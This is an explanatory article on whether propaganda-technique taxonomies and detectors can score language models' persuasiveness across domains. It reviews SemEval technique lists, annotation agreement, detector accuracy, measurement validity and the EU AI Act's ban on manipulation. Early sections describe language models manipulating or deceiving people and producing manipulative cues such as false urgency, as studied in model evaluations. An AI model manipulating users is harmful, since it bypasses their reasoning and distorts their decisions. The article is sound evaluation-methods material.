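# Can propaganda-technique taxonomies measure how persuasive language models are across domains?

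## What would it mean to score a model's persuasiveness by its techniques?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write text that can change what people believe and do. The direct way to measure this is an experiment in which researchers ask people for their views, have some of them read the model's text or talk with the model, and compare any change in their views with that in a control group. Such experiments take time and money. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 participants across nine studies to test one Google model on three topics.

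Counting persuasion techniques costs much less than running an experiment. Researchers who study propaganda and disinformation have listed named ways of trying to influence a reader that show in a text's wording, such as appeal to fear, name-calling and casting doubt on an opponent. A fixed list of these techniques is called a taxonomy, and a developer who scores a model's text against it is using it as a rubric. Researchers have also labelled thousands of texts with the techniques, and a program trained on those labels, called a detector, can mark the techniques in a model's output without a human reader. The hope is that the model with more techniques in its text would also be the more persuasive one in any domain, meaning the subject matter of the text, so the score could replace the experiment. How reasonable that hope is depends on what one takes the score to measure.

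### Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda and disinformation

Persuasion is the broadest of these terms. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, use it for any attempt, successful or not, to influence a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions, motivations or behaviour. They distinguish persuading from convincing, which works through evidence and logical demonstration. Akbulut and colleagues instead treat an appeal to evidence as one kind of persuasion, "rational persuasion". Their wider usage is better suited to measuring language models, because evidence also changes minds, and a score that ignored it would miss part of a model's ability to persuade.

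Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. A manipulator bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, whereas a rational persuader offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation, but coercion is not manipulation because it works by restricting a person's options. Google DeepMind's researchers use the term "manipulative cues" for the visible signs of manipulation in a model's text, such as false urgency.

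*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) uses a standard definition of propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" in the propagandist's interest. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads knowingly, so a fact-checker can compare it with what is known. Propaganda is harder to detect because it often consists of true facts, selected and presented with a slant.

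A propaganda technique can appear in a true text. Suppose an engineer warns a town that the dam above it has cracked and that anyone who stays the night may drown. The warning fits the usual definition of an appeal to fear, because it builds support for leaving by making people afraid to stay, yet it may be entirely accurate. A false text can also contain none of the techniques on a typical list, as when someone reports a fabricated trial result in flat prose with a sample size and a percentage. A technique count therefore cannot establish whether a text is false or manipulative.

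### Three quantities

The technique rate is either the share of a text's sentences in which a reader or detector marks a technique, or the number of marked places per article. If a detector finds loaded language (words with strong emotional implications) in 10 of an article's 40 sentences, the rate is 25%. A count per article rises with the article's length. A detector that processes one sentence at a time cannot detect a technique that spans several, so Jose and colleagues left out repetition.

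Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive readers or judges say a text is. For example, a reader might compare two versions of a charity appeal and pick the second as more persuasive. That judgment counts as a measurement even if the reader donates nothing and doesn't change their opinion of the charity.

Persuasive effect is the change in belief or behaviour that a message causes, measured against a control group. Jose and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, published in 2024, that used propaganda written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Of the participants who read it, 43.5% agreed with the article's thesis, compared with 24.4% of the control group, an effect of 19.1 percentage points. Readers cannot tell from this figure which techniques the articles contained.

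These quantities can differ. A reader may find a speech stirring without changing her opinion, perhaps because she already agreed. Another may recognise an appeal to fear as a tactic and trust the writer less for it. Someone may also decide what to buy from a table of prices that nobody would call persuasive.

### Judging persuasive language without naming techniques

Pauli and colleagues chose to base their benchmark on human judgement instead of a list of techniques. They took short English texts from five existing collections of news articles, clickbait teasers, online debates, conversations about giving to charity and US presidential debates. One of three language models (GPT-4, LLaMA3 or Mixtral) then rewrote each text to sound either more or less persuasive at a similar length, which produced 2,697 pairs. Three annotators with degrees in the arts or humanities judged each pair. They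 had to choose the text with the more persuasive language, with no option to answer "neither", and mark the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

The researchers turned each judgement into a number from 1 to 3, positive if the annotator chose the original and negative if the annotator chose the rewrite, and averaged the three:

PS = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3, which lies between −3 and +3.

Judgements of +1, +2 and +3 average to a score of 2, which means the rewrite toned the original down. A score near zero is ambiguous, because the three annotators may all have seen little difference or may have disagreed. For example, +2, −1 and −1 also average to zero. Overall agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but it varied with the material. When the instruction was to make texts from an online debating forum more persuasive, the annotators' choices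 agreed with the instruction no better than chance.

Pauli and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict the scores, so that they could test new language models without new annotators. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, compared with 0.388 for the difference in length between the two texts alone. It still predicted the scores well when tested on a collection withheld from training. The researchers used it to score text from five language models and found that all five could raise or lower persuasive language on request. When asked only to paraphrase, the models tended to lower it, but LLaMA3 wrote much more persuasive-sounding text when told to act as a tabloid journalist than as a science journalist.

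Their reasons for avoiding technique lists also apply to using one as a rubric. Existing lists are specific to a domain and an intention, and no finite list of fallacies covers every domain. Fine categories are harder to detect than coarse ones, for both people and programs. Any total score built from techniques also requires the researcher to decide how severe each one is, for instance whether one appeal to fear outweighs three loaded words, while comparing two whole texts does not.

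Pauli and colleagues note that their method does not show what makes the chosen text more persuasive, and they suggest combining it with technique labels. The score compares a rewrite with its source, so it cannot measure the persuasiveness of something a model writes from scratch. The source texts also already showed signs of persuasion, which left plenty for a neutral paraphrase to remove. Because the annotators judged style, a high score is evidence of perceived persuasiveness but does not show whether the text actually persuades readers.

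### What "validated" can mean

Researchers call a measure validated for quite different reasons. Validating a technique score involves at least five claims, and showing that one holds does not show that the next does.

Annotators must agree, because if two trained readers mark different sentences as appeals to fear, there is no stable quantity to count. Researchers correct raw agreement for chance, since two people who each mark half the sentences at random will match on about half of them.

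A detector must then reproduce the annotators' labels, because nobody will read every output of every model by hand. The detector can fail even on techniques where annotators agree fairly well. When Jose and colleagues checked machine-written articles, human experts reached moderate agreement on "doubt" (questioning someone's credibility), but the detector's agreement with them was low, and the researchers dropped the technique from their analysis.

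A measure has content validity if it covers everything it is meant to measure. Jose and colleagues trained detectors for six of the eighteen techniques labelled in a news corpus. Those six account for 75% of the corpus's labels, but that figure doesn't show how much of persuasion the eighteen techniques cover. More annotation with the same list wouldn't show this either, because annotators who have no label for a series of accurate statistics will agree that there is nothing to mark.

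A measure has criterion validity if it predicts the outcome it stands for, which here is persuasive effect. To test this, researchers need technique rates and experimental results for the same messages, so they can check whether the two rise together. Even a complete list of techniques could fail this test, since a technique may have no effect or put readers off. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether a model succeeded in changing beliefs or behaviour.

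The most demanding property is measurement invariance: the same score means the same thing in every group or domain. Write S for the score, θ for how persuasive a text really is, and d for its domain. Invariance then requires

P(S | θ, d) = P(S | θ)

for every domain, so that among equally persuasive texts the topic makes no difference to the scores one should expect. Technique rates could easily violate this. A report on the shelling of a city will contain words like "slaughter" because of what happened there, while the same density of emotional language in an article on mortgage rates would suggest a writer working hard on the reader.

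Good prediction within each domain does not guarantee invariance across domains. Suppose a technique rate of 10% goes with an effect of two percentage points in health texts and six in finance texts. The rate might rank texts correctly within each domain, but using it to compare the domains would still mislead. For the same reason, the success of Pauli and colleagues' scorer on unseen collections is encouraging but limited evidence. It shows that the ranking of pairs carries over to new material, but it does not show whether a one-point difference means as much in a presidential debate as in a charity appeal.

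### Who wants such a measure

Several AI developers now discuss manipulation in the documents they publish with new models, and Google DeepMind included test results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues explain that a count of cues would be attractive before release because a developer can reliably observe what a model writes at that stage, but not what happens to the people who will later use it. If cues strongly predicted outcomes, counting them could become a workable pre-release test. Akbulut and colleagues also regard an attempt to manipulate as a harm in itself, whether or not it works, so they would still have some use for a count of cues even if it predicted nothing.

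Regulators have an interest too. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under further conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out four that must all hold:

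- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys techniques of the kinds named.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines do not bind the courts. According to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states at a consultation meeting saw no need to amend the list of bans, largely because they had little experience of applying it. An amending law of July 2026 added two bans, one on systems that generate intimate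 images without consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the main changes by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists no change to the ban on manipulation.

A technique rate is relevant to the second condition at most, and only loosely. The European Commission says the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is transparent and accurate. Accuracy alone is not a defence, since the EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer law that even correct information can mislead through its presentation. Harm also matters independently of technique. In the Commission's example, a therapeutic chatbot that used subliminal methods to help people stop smoking would fall outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely. Authorities can act before behaviour is distorted,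 but they need sufficient indication that distortion is likely, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's impact. A technique score could count as such an indication only if someone first showed that it predicts what people do.

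## Which technique lists exist, and what do they contain?

Most computational research on persuasion techniques uses one family of lists, which overlapping teams have revised several times since 2019. They built the lists to analyse news, memes and political debate, not to score language models. Each revision changed what would be counted as a technique, so a developer who wants to use a list as a rubric has to choose a version.

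### From seven devices to eighteen techniques

The family goes back to the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organisation of the 1930s that taught the public to recognise propaganda. Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee set out its seven "devices" in a 1939 book on the radio speeches of the priest Charles Coughlin. Chee, Rubini and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Influence Narratives*, define them roughly as follows:

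- Name-calling gives an opponent a negative label.
- Glittering generalities attach vague words of virtue to a cause.
- Transfer borrows the prestige of something revered, or the stigma of something disliked.
- Testimonial uses the word of a respected person.
- Plain folks presents the speaker as an ordinary person.
- Card stacking selects the facts that make a case look as good or as bad as possible.
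- Bandwagon invites people to do what the majority is doing.

Scholars have not agreed on how many propaganda techniques there are. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) compared lists of seven and 24 techniques with a Wikipedia article that had 69. They explain that some authors leave techniques out, while others define one technique so broadly that it includes another. They settled on 18 techniques that occur in journalism and that an annotator can judge from the text alone.

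Card stacking failed the second test because a reader has to consult other sources to find out which facts a writer left out. Its absence is a serious gap, since selective use of facts is so common in propaganda. Name-calling and bandwagon stayed on the list, and testimonial became part of "appeal to authority". Part of transfer survived in "reductio ad Hitlerum", which means turning people against an idea by saying that a hated group likes it. Glittering generalities and plain folks have no separate entries. Most of the additions were fallacies, such as the straw man, or features of wording, such as loaded language and repetition.

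The researchers applied the list to 451 English news articles from 48 outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, had classed 13 of the outlets as propagandistic, and these supplied 82.5% of the articles. One site, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133. The team hired professional annotators after finding in early trials that non-professionals rarely saw propaganda in a text they agreed with.

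The annotators marked 7,485 fragments. Loaded language and name-calling made up just over half of them, while straw man appeared 15 times and bandwagon 17. An unweighted total from this list therefore largely counts emotive words and labels.

### Fourteen techniques for a competition, twenty-two for memes

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build programs for the same language task and test them on the same data. For *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) cut the 18 techniques to 14 because some had only a handful of examples, and a program learns poorly from so few. The annotators had already finished most of their work with the longer list.

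They merged whataboutism (answering a criticism with a charge of hypocrisy), straw man and red herring because all three draw attention away from the argument. They also merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum because both judge an idea by who else likes it. Obfuscation (deliberately unclear wording) was also rare, but it didn't fit with any other technique, so they dropped it. They added 90 articles from the same outlets, bringing the corpus to 536.

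These mergers made sense for the competition but would be awkward in a rubric. Someone studying how a model persuades would want to separate bandwagon, which draws readers towards an idea, from reductio ad Hitlerum, which drives them away from one.

*SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) turned to memes, defined as photographs with a short text on top. It went back to the 18 separate techniques and added two from other inventories, smears (attacks on someone's reputation) and glittering generalities. These 20 apply to text. Two more, transfer and appeal to strong emotions, apply only to images, for a total of 22.

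"Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes" describes a dataset of 950 English memes from 26 public Facebook groups about politics, vaccines, COVID-19 and gender equality. The average meme had fewer than two sentences of text, and the attack was often in the image. Annotators found smears in 263 memes when they read only the text, but in 602 when they could also see the image.

### Twenty-three techniques in six categories, then twenty-five

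Later work mostly builds on the revision by Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, which sorted the techniques into six categories and raised their number to 23. Some techniques only changed names, with bandwagon becoming "appeal to popularity" and reductio ad Hitlerum becoming "guilt by association", which covers comparisons with any despised group.

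They also split whataboutism in two. The 2019 definition had combined accusing an opponent of hypocrisy with changing the subject, but a speaker can do the first without the second. The accusation became "appeal to hypocrisy", under attacks on reputation, and whataboutism now covers only the change of subject. They also took smears from the meme list, renaming the technique "questioning the reputation", and added appeals to values, appeals to time and consequential oversimplification (the slippery slope).

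The corpus has 1,612 news articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. The English articles are the ones from the earlier news corpus, with adjusted labels. The others date from 2020 to mid-2022 and cover subjects such as the pandemic, abortion law, migration and the war in Ukraine. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues explain in their guidelines for annotators, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (2023), that they chose sources that would yield mostly "highly polarised content rich in persuasion techniques". The corpus therefore gives a detector plenty of examples to learn from but is a poor guide to how often the techniques occur in ordinary writing.

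The same annotators also recorded each article's genre (reporting, opinion or satire) and its framing, meaning the aspects of an issue that the writer emphasizes, such as cost, morality or security. The researchers regard genre, framing and techniques as complementary parts of what makes a text persuasive, so a score that counts only techniques leaves out the other two.

The newest version has 25 techniques, including false equivalence and appeal to pity, which were added for a 2025 competition on parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task* gives the definitions and cites a website on logical fallacies for both additions. They may have been added because they are familiar from debating.

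Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, applied the 25 techniques to 79 documents from the Bulgarian parliament, 53 from the Polish parliament and 90 sets of Russian posts on Telegram. False equivalence was the rarest technique, with 74 of the 7,412 cases.

The table gives all 25, with the year in which each one entered the family.

| Category | Technique | Short definition | Since |
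|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack on reputation:** targets a person, group or thing instead of the topic | Name calling or labelling | An insulting or flattering label | 2019 |
| | Guilt by association | A link to a group, event or idea that the audience hates | 2019 |
| | Casting doubt | Doubts about competence or credibility in place of an argument | 2019 |
| | Appeal to hypocrisy | A charge of inconsistency or double standards | 2023 |
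| | Questioning the reputation | Strong negative claims about character or morals | 2021 |
| **Justification:** a claim with an appeal to support it | Flag-waving | Pride in a nation or other group, or its benefit | 2019 |
| | Appeal to authority | The standing of a source, whether or not it is a real expert | 2019 |
| | Appeal to popularity | The claim that everyone agrees or does the same | 2019 |
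| | Appeal to values | Something the audience prizes, such as fairness or tradition | 2023 |
| | Appeal to fear, prejudice | Fear of an idea or of its alternative, or repulsion at it | 2019 |
| **Distraction:** leads away from the topic | Strawman | Refutation of a distorted version of an opponent's argument | 2019 |
| | Whataboutism | A counter-accusation that changes the subject | 2019 |
| | Red herring | An irrelevant topic | 2019 |
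| | Appeal to pity | Pity or guilt in place of evidence | 2025 |
| **Simplification:** makes a problem look simpler than it is | Causal oversimplification | A single cause for something that has several | 2019 |
| | False dilemma or no choice | Two options, or only one, where more exist | 2019 |
| | Consequential oversimplification | An unproven chain from a first step to a dire or wonderful outcome | 2023 |
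| | False equivalence | Equal treatment of very different things that share one feature | 2025 |
| **Call:** urges people to act or think in some way | Slogans | A brief, striking phrase | 2019 |
| | Conversation killer | A phrase that discourages thought or discussion | 2019 |
| | Appeal to time | The argument that the moment for action has come | 2023 |
| **Manipulative wording:** affects the reader through choice of words | Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications, good or bad | 2019 |
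| | Obfuscation, intentional vagueness, confusion | Deliberately unclear wording | 2019 |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem greater or smaller than it is | 2019 |
| | Repetition | The same word, phrase, story or image again and again | 2019 |

Several of these definitions overlap, so the annotators need rules for choosing between them. An emotive word counts as name-calling if it characterises a person or thing, and as loaded language otherwise. Doubt about someone's ability is "casting doubt", while an attack on their morals is "questioning the reputation". If a writer mentions freedom or democracy only to describe something, not to support an argument, the label is loaded language rather than appeal to values. The definitions also describe a strawman as a type of red herring and a conversation killer as a form of loaded language.

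The distraction and simplification categories consist mostly of faulty reasoning, while justification also includes legitimate arguments. For example, citing a genuine expert is not a fallacy, but it still gets the label "appeal to authority" when the writer relies on the expert's standing. A high total could therefore come from a text full of fallacies or from one that relies heavily on well-chosen experts.

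### An annotated passage

The invented passage below shows how labelling works. It could come from a leaflet about a local bus route.

> On Tuesday the council will vote on whether to butcher the valley's bus service. Councillor Webb has never managed so much as a bus stop, so why should anyone trust this bean-counter's figures? If the number 9 goes, the school will close, then the shops, and within five years nobody will live here at all. Dr Amin, who has studied rural transport for twenty years, says the route gained 12% more passengers last year.

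An annotator marks a span, which is the exact stretch of text that contains the technique, and gives it a label. With the 25-technique list, the result might look like this:

| Sentence | Span | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "butcher" | Loaded language |
| 2 | the whole sentence | Casting doubt |
| 2 | "bean-counter" | Name calling or labelling |
| 3 | the whole sentence | Consequential oversimplification |
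| 3 | the whole sentence | Appeal to fear, prejudice |
| 4 | the whole sentence | Appeal to authority, or no label |

In the first sentence, the span is a single word because Piskorski and colleagues told annotators to mark only the emotive word or phrase for loaded language. In the second, the span for the insult lies within the span for a longer attack on Webb's competence. Da San Martino and colleagues often found this combination in news, where writers use name-calling or loaded language to strengthen an expression of doubt.

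The third sentence gets two labels on the same span. It describes a chain of disasters without showing that any step is likely, and it uses the last one to frighten the reader. The annotator doesn't check whether the school would close, because under the guidelines annotators use no outside knowledge and keep their work separate from fact-checking.

Only the fourth sentence is disputable. One annotator might see a fact with its source, while another might conclude from the words "who has studied rural transport for twenty years" that the writer wants the reader to accept the figure because of who supplied it. Under the definition, the label depends on whether the tone uses the expert's standing, and reasonable people will judge the tone differently. Annotators who remain unsure are supposed to leave the text unmarked.

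This one decision changes the share of sentences with a technique from 75% to 100%. The choice of list also matters. The 2020 list of 14 techniques doesn't include slippery slope, so the third sentence would probably get only one label, and the leaflet's total, not counting any label for Dr Amin, would fall from five to four. The passenger figure, which is the only evidence in the passage, gets either no label or the label that the guidelines illustrate with an appeal to the Pope on a point of doctrine.

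### A codebook that adds principles from psychology

Other researchers have built lists outside this family, including one of 48 strategies drawn from fact-checked claims and one of 40 techniques for auditing chatbots. Two lists from 2026 are redesigns of the SemEval lists.

Chee and colleagues wanted a list that suited ordinary social media users as well as professional propagandists. They started with the seven devices of 1939, the 18 techniques of 2019 and psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. Cialdini's principles are that people tend to return favours (reciprocity), stay consistent with what they have said or done (commitment), follow their peers (social proof), defer to authority, value what is scarce, agree with people they like, and trust those who share their identity (unity).

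The initial list had 32 entries, with considerable duplication. The researchers combined social proof with bandwagon, and liking with plain folks. They split authority into positive transfer, negative transfer and testimonial. They also split commitment into three techniques, with repetition and inconsistency as separate entries. The final codebook has 20 techniques.

They removed red herring and straw man because a coder needs outside knowledge to recognise them. Da San Martino and colleagues had applied much the same test in 2019 and kept both. The decisions may differ because news articles often report the argument that someone is distorting, whereas tweets seldom have room for it. They also brought back card stacking, which the 2019 list left out, as three fallacies that a coder can recognise without checking facts: hasty generalisation, false equivalence and causal fallacy.

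Many entries list the parts a text must contain to count as an example of the technique. A hasty generalisation, for example, needs an isolated event, a group and a general claim about that group. A tweet that reports a murder by one extremist and concludes that his whole religion is violent has all three, but a tweet that condemns only the murderer lacks the general claim.

The codebook reflects the tweets the team developed it from, which South and Southeast Asian accounts posted about two attacks in France in October 2020. The attacks came after the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* republished caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad. The team took the most retweeted 5% of original tweets in each of five languages, read the non-English ones in machine translation, and kept the 5,982 that contained at least one technique. More than 55% of these contained loaded language.

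As a result, some broad principles have narrow definitions. Cialdini's principle of reciprocity would cover a free sample in a shop, but here reciprocity means returning the favours of Allah or the Prophet, or punishing those who insult them. Positive transfer means quoting religious texts and leaders. Loaded language covers only strongly negative words, although the SemEval definition includes positive ones. Researchers would have to rewrite much of this codebook before using it on holiday advertisements written by a model.

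The same name can also mean different things in different lists. In the codebook, "false dilemma" includes slippery-slope arguments, so the bus leaflet's third sentence would count as a false dilemma although it offers no choice between two options. Two studies that each report a rate of false dilemmas may therefore have counted different things. The codebook has no entry for casting doubt, and mockery of Webb's judgement would fall under name-calling. The sentence about Dr Amin would be easier to label than before, because any statement from an authority counts as a testimonial.

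Since most influential messages combine techniques, the researchers then used a statistical method to group tweets with similar combinations into seven strategies. One uses testimonies to prompt action, and another uses contrast to praise one side and condemn the other. The same emotive word can serve either strategy, so readers can learn more about a message's purpose from its strategy than from a count of individual techniques.

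### Grouping techniques by intent

*Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova et al., 2026) starts from the writer's purpose. It criticizes the SemEval lists because a label such as loaded language describes how a message persuades but not why someone wrote it. A writer might use the same angry words to excuse an invasion or to rally support for its victims.

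They worked with English tweets from the beginning of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine. Five annotators described the intent of 300 tweets in their own words, without any list in front of them. The researchers had GPT-4 cluster the descriptions, then refined the clusters in discussion and tested the result on 500 tweets. The outcome was 17 detailed labels under five broad intents:

- *Distort reality and rewrite the past*, for example with selective history or invented quotations.
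- *Shift blame and justify aggression*, for example by presenting the attacker as the victim.
- *Delegitimise the opponent*, for example by describing enemies as animals or monsters.
- *Manufacture consent and identity*, for example with talk of certain victory or of "us" against "them".
- *Confuse and distract*, for example with rumours and unconfirmed reports.

The schema has labels for things that the SemEval lists spread across several labels or miss, such as conspiracy stories and attempts to make people distrust the media. It distinguishes far less between kinds of faulty reasoning, putting most of the faulty arguments that SemEval separates under one label, "logical fallacies". It also drops the rule that annotators should judge only what is in the text, since they can't label a quotation as fabricated without knowing that nobody said it.

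The researchers found that people agreed less when labelling intent with this schema than when labelling wording with a technique-based one. They attribute much of the disagreement to tweets that plausibly serve several intents at once. Of seven people who labelled one sarcastic tweet about Nazis, three thought it was meant to delegitimise an opponent, two to shift blame and two to distort reality. The schema's categories also overlap, since "us against them" language falls under both delegitimising opponents and manufacturing consent.

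Intent labels would be less useful to a developer testing a language model than they are to an analyst of wartime tweets. The developer wrote the prompt, so they usually know the text's purpose already and want to find out how the model pursued it. Many of the labels are also specific to this war, with definitions that mention NATO, Soviet nostalgia and Ukraine's Azov battalion. A label for justifying aggression, for example, would not apply to a model's pitch for a pension plan. Stähelin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown the schema's advantages on data other than their own.

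## How reliable are the labels on the news they were made for?

Deciding whether the leaflet's sentence about Dr Amin is an appeal to authority takes judgement, and every labelled corpus consists of thousands of such decisions. A detector trained on them can repeat the annotators' mistakes and make its own.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences and each marks 20 as containing loaded language. They have 12 of these in common, so both leave 72 sentences unmarked and they agree on 84 of the 100. But if each had picked 20 sentences at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, mostly by leaving the same sentences alone. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

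κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare techniques. If two annotators each mark two sentences in 100 as a straw man, and only one sentence is marked by both, they agree on 98% of the sentences, but kappa is only 0.49.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the loaded-language example, the annotators disagree on 16% of sentences and would disagree on about 32% by chance, so alpha is also about 0.50. Unlike kappa, alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped part of the material. Piskorski and colleagues give 0.667 as the recommended minimum, while *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) treats anything above 0.8 as high agreement.

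In their basic forms, both statistics assume that annotators judge the same ready-made units, such as sentences. But annotators of propaganda usually choose their own spans. One might mark "butcher" in the bus leaflet and another "butcher the valley's bus service", so researchers need a rule for how closely the two match. A statistic called gamma pairs up the spans to minimize the total mismatch in position and label, including a penalty for each unpaired span. It then compares this mismatch with the average for randomly placed annotations. If the best pairing has a mismatch of 0.6 and random annotations average 0.8, gamma is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. Gamma tends to give low scores, so 0.25 on gamma isn't as bad as 0.25 on kappa.

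### Before and after the annotators talk

Da San Martino and colleagues piloted the annotation of their 2019 news corpus by having four professional annotators independently label six articles. The annotators' agreement on spans and their labels, measured by gamma, was 0.31, which the researchers considered low even for a pessimistic measure. They therefore added a consolidation stage for the full corpus. Two annotators labelled each article alone, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to discuss every instance and decide on the final labels.

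Before these meetings, gamma was 0.24 for one pair of annotators and 0.28 for the other. Afterwards, gamma between each annotator and the final labels ranged from 0.39 to 0.74.

The later figures do not show that the definitions produce agreement, because the researchers compared the annotators with labels that the annotators had helped to decide. If one annotator marked ten passages, the other marked ten different ones, and all 20 were kept at the meeting, the two would have agreed on nothing. Yet each would have found half of the final labels and marked nothing outside them. A proper test of the definitions would need a second team, with its own consolidator, to label the same articles.

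Consolidation can still improve the labels, because most of the disagreement came from annotators missing passages. When the researchers ignored the technique names and compared only the spans, gamma rose just slightly, to 0.30 and 0.34, which suggests that annotators who noticed the same passage usually gave it the same name. In the first stage, only one annotator of a pair spotted 11,122 of the instances, and 5,921 of these (53%) were kept after the consolidation meetings. Since the final corpus has 7,485 instances, most of them were probably first spotted by only one annotator. Discussion can recover a passage that one annotator missed but is less likely to recover one that both missed, so the corpus probably still lacks some instances.

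For the 2020 competition, Da San Martino and colleagues had at least three other experts review the labels on the 90 test articles. These experts had not taken part in the original annotation, so the test labels are more trustworthy than those the competing programs were trained on.

Piskorski and colleagues gave their annotators much more support, but agreement was still modest. About 40 people took part, and 80% had labelled similar texts before. The annotators had a 60-page guide, online training, weekly meetings and weekly reports on where they differed from their partners. On the six-language corpus later used for the SemEval-2023 competition, alpha before discussion was 0.342, about half the recommended minimum.

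The researchers then ranked the annotators by how well their work matched the final labels. Alpha was 0.415 in the better half and 0.250 in the weaker half. Two Italian curators, experienced annotators who led the discussions, reached 0.588. Practice seems to help, although the curators' figure comes from one pair in one language.

Piskorski and colleagues interpret the 0.342 as a sign of how difficult the curators' work was, not of how good the final labels are. This is partly reasonable, because the curators resolved conflicts, added labels that only one annotator had spotted, and sorted the marked snippets alphabetically to check whether similar wording had received similar labels. But a corpus can be consistent simply because one curator applied a personal reading throughout. The Italian curators' score is the closest test of whether another curator would have made the same choices, and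 it is still below the minimum.

Agreement is often higher on short texts, where annotators are less likely to overlook a passage than in a 900-word news article. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* reports an alpha of 0.76 between two annotators on social media posts that mix English with Urdu. Chee and colleagues had two people code 300 tweets using their more detailed definitions, and agreement was 0.64 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance. Dimitrov and colleagues report an alpha of 0.83 for one annotator of memes, but this again compares the annotator's labels with consolidated labels.

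### How well detectors reproduce the labels

A detector can mark passages that the annotators left alone, or miss passages that they marked. Precision is the share of its marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the annotators' marks that it finds. Suppose the annotators marked 50 sentences as appeals to fear and the detector marks 40, of which 30 are correct. Its precision is 30/40 = 0.75 and its recall is 30/50 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two and stays low if either is low:

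F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

F1 doesn't correct for chance. In the 2019 test articles, about 24% of sentences contained a technique, so a program that marked every sentence would have scored 0.39. The best detector that Da San Martino and colleagues built scored 0.61. Its best score for finding the exact span and naming the technique was 0.23.

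A detector's overall F1 also depends on how researchers average it over techniques. A macro-average gives each technique equal weight, while a micro-average pools all the instances, so common techniques count for more. A detector that scores 0.80 on loaded language and 0.10 on straw man has a macro-average of 0.45, but its micro-average could be close to 0.80 if nearly all the instances were loaded language.

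The 2020 competition had two tasks. In one, programs had to find the spans that contained any technique, and the winner's official F1 was 0.52. The organisers later found a bug in the scoring software and published corrected scores, which barely changed the ranking. In the other task, programs were given the correct spans and only had to name the technique, and the winner scored 0.62.

The winning system's F1 for naming techniques was 0.77 on loaded language and 0.74 on name-calling, the two most common techniques. It was 0.56 on doubt, 0.45 on appeal to fear, 0.23 on causal oversimplification and 0.08 on the merged category of bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum. The system did poorly on the rare techniques even though naming was the easier task and the test articles came from the same outlets as the training articles.

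Piskorski and colleagues showed how much the difficulty of detecting techniques depends on the level of detail required. They trained a single model on their 23 techniques and scored its output at several levels. The table gives the micro-averaged F1 for each.

| Where the detector must place the technique | Any technique | Six categories | 23 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right paragraph | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
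| In the right sentence | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| On the right words | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The researchers consider the score of 0.83 good enough to flag paragraphs for a human analyst. It would be a poor measure of persuasion. The articles average 24 paragraphs and 25 marked techniques, so a program that flagged every paragraph might also score well. A developer who wants a profile of techniques, such as whether a model relies more on fear or on flattery, needs the scores in the right-hand column.

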